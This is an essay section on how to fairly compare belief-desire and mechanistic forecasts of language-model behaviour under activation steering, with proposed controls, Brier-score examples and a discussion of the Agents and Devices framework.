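The compact mechanistic forecasts that have succeeded are mostly about whether steering will work, at which layer, and whether it will degrade the answer. Nobody could have predicted these results from a model's beliefs and desires. Attributions of belief have better predicted what a system does after an intervention changes specific content, as with the edited board in Othello-GPT and the mice that avoided a harmless room. These are the clearest cases because the experimenters chose the content before they saw the behaviour. For most of the language-model results, including Sonnet's mistaken addition, no one seems to have published a belief-desire forecast beforehand. No one has shown that either method can predict that a model will claim to be a bridge when its bridge feature is turned up.

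## What a fair comparison would require

Mechanistic accounts and accounts based on beliefs and desires have successfully predicted different things, so their successes don't show which method is better. A fair comparison would require both methods to predict the same behaviour after the same intervention. A search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that did this, but two studies from 2026 each ran about half of such a comparison.

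### Two halves of the experiment

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked whether one number, treated as a model's degree of belief, is enough to predict its answers to many questions. In one setting, the model read a patient's details and answered 16 questions, and this was done for each of 500 patients. Three questions asked how likely the patient was to have chronic kidney disease, and 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to order a test or accept a bet. Smolin and Wilder inferred the number from the answers to one group of questions and used it to predict the answers to the other.

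For the most capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Accuracy was similar in the other two settings, a party game with hidden roles and the results of social science experiments. Predictions for the most capable models stayed accurate even when Smolin and Wilder fitted their equations in two settings and tested them in the third. Weaker models were much less predictable. Most of the decisions came with a stated threshold or payoff, so the experimenters largely gave the model its goals. They also didn't change anything inside the model.

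Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, ran the mechanistic half of such a comparison. They steered three small models towards one behaviour at a time, such as being concise, and measured the effect on 66 others. To make their forecasts, they used only ordinary, unsteered text to learn how a change at one layer usually carries over to a later one, and which directions at the later layer go with each behaviour. They then worked out where a steering direction would end up, and which behaviours that would strengthen or weaken. For the tenth of side effects that they predicted to be largest, they correctly predicted whether the behaviour would strengthen or weaken 68 to 78 per cent of the time, compared with 50 to 58 per cent for always guessing the more common outcome.

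Nobody in this study predicted the side effects from beliefs and desires. The closest method compared the written descriptions of the behaviours, and it hardly predicted the side effects (correlations of 0.07 to 0.10, against 0.35 to 0.39 for the full method). But similarity is a poor substitute for reasoning about an agent, because the similarity between two descriptions is the same in both directions, while the side effects often differed. For example, steering one model towards thoroughness made it admit more uncertainty, while steering it towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Thinking of the model as a person might make sense of this, since a thorough adviser lists her doubts and an adviser who mainly wants to admit doubts may stop there, but that explanation is easy to give once the result is known.

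Steering and betting would work well together. Suppose researchers steer a model towards the belief that a patient has kidney disease, ask it how likely the disease is, and then offer it bets. A bet that gains r points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise is worth taking when the probability of disease is above 1/(r + 1). Smolin and Wilder used values of r for which this break-even probability is 33, 20, 10 and 5 per cent. A model that puts the probability at 15 per cent should take only the 10 and 5 per cent bets. If steering raises its estimate to 25 per cent, it should also take the 20 per cent bet but still refuse the 33 per cent one. If steering has only made it more likely to say yes, it may well accept all four.

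### Six conditions

Both forecasters must know that someone has intervened. The failed forecast for Golden Gate Claude came from a predictor who didn't know about the clamp, whereas a mechanistic forecaster starts with that knowledge. Comparing their forecasts would mostly measure this difference in information.

Each forecaster should also get a description of the intervention in terms she can use. The mechanistic forecaster learns the layer, the direction, how the researchers made it, and how strongly they applied it. The belief-desire forecaster might read, "The model now thinks it much more likely that this patient has kidney disease." The people who write these descriptions must not have seen the steered answers, or hindsight will influence what they write, as it does when someone reads the bridge transcripts and then diagnoses an obsession. They must also be free to say that no change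 of belief or desire fits. Two or three people should write descriptions independently, because a single poor description could make a good forecaster predict badly.

The belief-desire forecaster and her mechanistic rival must predict the same outcomes in the same amount of detail. Belief-desire forecasts are usually about acts, such as recommending a test, while many mechanistic forecasts are about single words, so scoring only acts or only words would favour one of them. Both should forecast the act and the word, and the experimenters should vary the wording so that the same act can be expressed in different words. This matters because a forecaster could be right about the letter a model prints but wrong about what it chooses. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) reports that, on a scale that compares steering with random directions, the average effect was 4.94 with the original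 answer format and zero when the researchers reversed it.

Forecasters must declare before the run which interventions their predictions cover. Bigelow and colleagues had a theoretical reason to expect their belief equation to fail under very strong steering, which pushes activity to where the model's belief is no longer defined. But they chose the range for their main analysis after seeing where the effects of steering stopped being steady. Choosing the range afterward is reasonable when the aim is to explain a curve, but in a contest it would let a forecaster exclude the cases she predicted wrongly.

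A mechanistic forecaster must also commit herself, including to the measurements she will use, because a sensible measurement can turn out to be useless. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested whether steering works better when examples with and without a behaviour produce very different activity. Across 50 behaviours, the size of that difference was almost unrelated to how well steering worked.

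*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) gives an example of committing in advance. Raj chose each layer and strength on one set of questions, then tested them unchanged on new questions. In one group, settings could lower the model's score by no more than one percentage point on any of three standard tests. Only 37.5 per cent of these both changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit on the new questions. With a limit of three points, 72.7 per cent did. Many settings that looked safe when Raj chose them therefore failed on new questions under the stricter limit, and a forecaster's declared scope could fail in the same way.

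The organisers also need to count the information and computing each forecaster uses. Ong and colleagues learned their forecasting method from at most about 2,000 ordinary answers per model, while measuring all the side effects took about 128,000 steered ones. Copying the measured side effects of the most similar behaviour predicted new cases better than their method did (correlations of 0.47 to 0.52), but only someone who had already taken those measurements could do this. They rightly list such methods separately, and a forecaster who runs a steered copy of the model belongs on that list too.

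The belief-desire forecaster also has a hidden resource, which is a lifetime of predicting people. If another language model makes the forecasts instead, the organisers should count the computation it uses and check that its training data didn't describe the experiment. Any recent model's training data probably includes descriptions of Golden Gate Claude.

Finally, both forecasters must predict the model's behaviour on ordinary prompts. If the belief-desire forecaster fails there too, her failures under steering aren't evidence of a problem specific to steering. Testing only interventions would also leave out the conditions in which people mostly use the intentional stance. Some of the ordinary prompts should use text to give the model the same belief as the steering does, for instance by adding an alarming blood test to the patient's notes. Smith and colleagues recommend small, deliberate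 prompt changes like this to find out what a model believes and how its beliefs affect its behaviour. The mechanistic forecaster must also predict the effect of the blood test, which may be harder for her than predicting the effect of a direction she can measure.

### Three controls

A forecaster who assumes steering changes nothing predicts the same probabilities for every steered model as for the unsteered one. When steering has a large effect, anyone who can't predict better than this has learned nothing from the description.

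Another forecaster gets only the label "kidney disease" and isn't told that the model believes anything about the patient. She would probably guess that the model will mention kidneys more. If she does as well as the belief-desire forecaster, attributing a belief added nothing beyond the topic. The same comparison is just as useful for checking the mechanistic forecaster, since much of that forecaster's success may come from the label. The opposite check is to withhold the label. Duan used no labels and compared the results with forecasts based only on how often or how strongly each feature was active.

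The last control, which the maze experiments also used, is a random direction of equal size. Ong and colleagues found that random directions moved their scores by about 0.007 on a four-point scale, compared with 0.20 to 0.25 for a typical side effect that passed their statistical test.

Random directions do sometimes change the outcome. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction at high strength lowered the measured outcome by nearly 8 percentage points, though steering in the chosen direction still had a much larger effect. The study notes that its single random direction is a limited control, so a fair comparison should use several. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) recommends stating strength as a share of the activity's normal size, so that a push of "equal size" means the same thing in different models. It also recommends testing a rival direction: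 if one direction makes a model more likely to choose Paris over Tokyo, a direction for Tokyo should do the reverse.

### Scoring the forecasts

Suppose the steered model recommends a test for the patient in 70 per cent of runs. The mechanistic forecaster had given this a probability of 0.8, the belief-desire forecaster 0.5, and the forecaster who assumed no change 0.1. A standard way to score them is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If the event has probability p and the forecast is f, the expected score is

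p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term, here 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, is a floor. Even a forecaster who knew the true rate would score 0.21 on average, because she couldn't know how each run would turn out. The other term is the penalty for getting the rate wrong:

- Mechanistic: (0.8 − 0.7)² + 0.21 = 0.22
- Belief-desire: (0.5 − 0.7)² + 0.21 = 0.25
- No change: (0.1 − 0.7)² + 0.21 = 0.57

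The belief-desire forecaster easily beats the assumption of no change. But she has done no better than someone who answers "fifty-fifty" to every question, since a forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens. The mechanistic forecaster leads her by only 0.03, and with these figures it would take about 340 independent runs for that gap to reach twice its standard error. Running the model 340 times on one patient would still test only a single pair of forecasts, so to compare the methods, the organisers would need many patients and many steering directions.

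### When a forecaster declines

Now the researchers raise the steering strength until most answers are gibberish. Garbled answers recommend nothing, so the model recommends a test in only 20 per cent of runs. The mechanistic forecaster expected strong steering to keep working fairly well and predicted 0.6. The belief-desire forecaster decided that no belief fitted the description and abstained. Suppose there are equal numbers of strong and mild steering cases.

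| Forecaster | Mild steering | Strong steering | Average over cases attempted | Share attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 100% |
| Belief-desire | 0.25 | Abstains | 0.25 | 50% |
| No change | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.37 | 100% |

The belief-desire forecaster has the better average score because she skipped the cases that hurt her rival's average. The mechanistic forecaster did better wherever both made a forecast. A forecaster who attempted only the easiest case could have a better average still. So anyone who reports an average should also report the share of cases attempted and the scores on the cases that both forecasters attempted (0.22 and 0.25 here).

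Counting abstentions as failures would instead be unfair to the belief-desire forecaster. She was right that she had nothing useful to say about gibberish, and the mechanistic forecaster was overconfident about it. The mechanistic forecaster should also be free to abstain, so that the organisers can compare the two when each forecasts the same share of cases.

The bottom row of the table is misleading. The forecaster who assumed no change does best under strong steering, even though she expected the model to explain fluently why the patient didn't need a test, when it actually produced nonsense. Scorers should therefore treat a garbled answer as a separate outcome and ask forecasters for its probability.

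Researchers could also check whether the belief-desire forecaster's abstentions were justified by having her write down a forecast for every case and seal the ones for cases she declines. The sealed forecasts wouldn't count towards her score. But if they turned out as accurate as the others, she had no reason to exclude those cases. If they were much worse, she knew the limits of her method.

### Agents and devices

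Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned a similar contest into mathematics. They describe a system either as a device, by a rule that says how it responds to what it meets, or as an agent, by the goal it pursues. Each description covers many hypotheses, and each hypothesis gives a probability to every action the system might take next. Averaging the hypotheses on one side, with more weight on those that have predicted well so far, gives that side's forecast. If we start with even odds between the two sides, Bayes' rule gives

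P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D)

where G is the probability that the agent side gave to the whole sequence of actions, and D is the probability that the device side gave to it.

They tried this on a triangle moving through a small maze that contained four coloured balloons. The agent hypotheses were that the triangle wanted to reach one of the balloons and usually took one of the best steps towards it. The device hypotheses predicted each move from the triangle's last move and whatever was in front of it, using rules such as "turn when there is a wall ahead". When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the path was about 940 times as probable under the agent hypotheses as under the device hypotheses, so the probability that the triangle was an agent was about 99.9 per cent. When it ran in circles or turned at every wall, the device hypotheses were far more probable. The agent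 hypotheses were still more probable when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was 36 steps away. Neither set of hypotheses predicted random moves well, but the device hypotheses did better, and the probability that the triangle was a device was 92 per cent.

This meets several of the conditions for a fair comparison. Both sides predict the same actions in the same detail, and neither can adjust a forecast after seeing the action. In the general version of the theory, a hypothesis with a longer description starts with less weight, so it must predict better than a shorter one to end up with the same weight.

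But a device in this sense specifies only the output for each input. It describes no internal components that could be clamped, so it is not a mechanistic account. The agents are also simple. In the maze they know where everything is, so none of them can hold a false belief, although the general theory allows for agents that are still learning about their surroundings. Their errors are equally likely however serious they are, whereas a mediocre chess player misses deep threats far more often than she gives away her queen.

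To handle interventions, both sides would need to account for a change i made by the experimenter, so G and D would become the probabilities of the behaviour given the inputs *and* i. The device side would need internal parts for i to act on, and the agent side would need a rule for translating i into a new belief or goal. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) describes earlier work that has part of such a rule, a map from a system's internal state to its beliefs about its surroundings, with equations that ensure the beliefs change sensibly as evidence comes in. According to the paper, there are generally many ways to interpret one system as an agent, so the map would have to be chosen before the run. Orseau and colleagues assume that every sequence of actions comes from an agent or a device, so the comparison would also need a third hypothesis for behaviour that has broken down.

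One of their refinements lets an agent change its goal along the way, with a probability of 1/(t + 1) at step t. Suppose an experimenter edits the triangle at step 19, changing its goal from the blue balloon to the green one. The formula gives a change of goal at that step a 1 in 20 chance, with or without an edit, so its predictions would switch to the green balloon only after the triangle had turned round. If the agent side were given information about the edit, it could assign the change a probability of 0.9 before the triangle moved.

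### What each position should predict

The three positions on the scope of the intentional stance lead to different expectations about such a comparison. The table applies them to mild steering towards a belief stated in advance, clamping a feature at about ten times its highest observed value, and ablating a component whose role nobody knows.

| Position | Mild steering towards a stated belief | Extreme clamping | Ablation of an unlabelled component |
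|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions lie outside the scope | No forecast. Other people's belief-desire forecasts should do no better than the label alone | No forecast | No forecast |
| The stance must answer for interventions | Belief-desire forecasts beat the label alone | Forecasts from the altered belief still beat "no change" | Answers that depend on the same belief change together or not at all |
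| It depends on the intervention | Belief-desire forecasts beat the label alone, and stay accurate on questions the experimenters didn't steer for | Abstains where no belief fits, and sealed forecasts do badly | Abstains until someone finds out what the component represents |

Those who put interventions outside the scope of the stance risk little, because they make no forecasts about them. But successful forecasts would weaken their best argument, which is that an intervention cuts a belief off from the agent's reasons and so leaves the predictor with nothing to rely on. If belief-desire forecasts clearly beat forecasts based on the label under mild steering, and the steered model took the 20 per cent bet while refusing the 33 per cent one, enough of its reasoning must have survived to support a prediction. Failures on ordinary prompts would damage their position more, since those are the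 only cases they say the stance covers.

If the intentional stance should be judged by its predictions under intervention, failures in the mild cases would count most against it. Suppose belief-desire forecasts do well on ordinary prompts, including the one with the alarming blood test, but do no better than the label when researchers steer the model towards the same belief. If this happened with many directions and several ways of making them, it would suggest that the attributions predict the model's behaviour without identifying its causes.

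Ablation could count against the same position if the model still output a 25 per cent chance of disease after a component was removed, but its bets no longer reflected that estimate. One such result wouldn't settle much, since the component might carry out the betting and have nothing to do with the belief, and other components might compensate for its loss. If no belief fits the model's answers under extreme clamping, the position's defenders can accept the failure or reply that the clamp didn't change a belief. That reply is reasonable, but defenders who give it are in effect adopting the view that the fairness of the test depends on the intervention.

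That view could fail in more ways than the other two. Its supporters must predict well in the mild cases, where they accept that the test is fair. Their sealed forecasts must also be less accurate than their open ones, or their distinction between a changed belief and mere damage marks no real difference. People who sort the interventions without seeing the results must also mostly agree. Suppose two of them sort 100 interventions, each calls half content-directed, and they agree on 55. They would agree on about 50 by chance, so the distinction would be too vague to use in deciding which tests are fair, however accurate the forecasts were.
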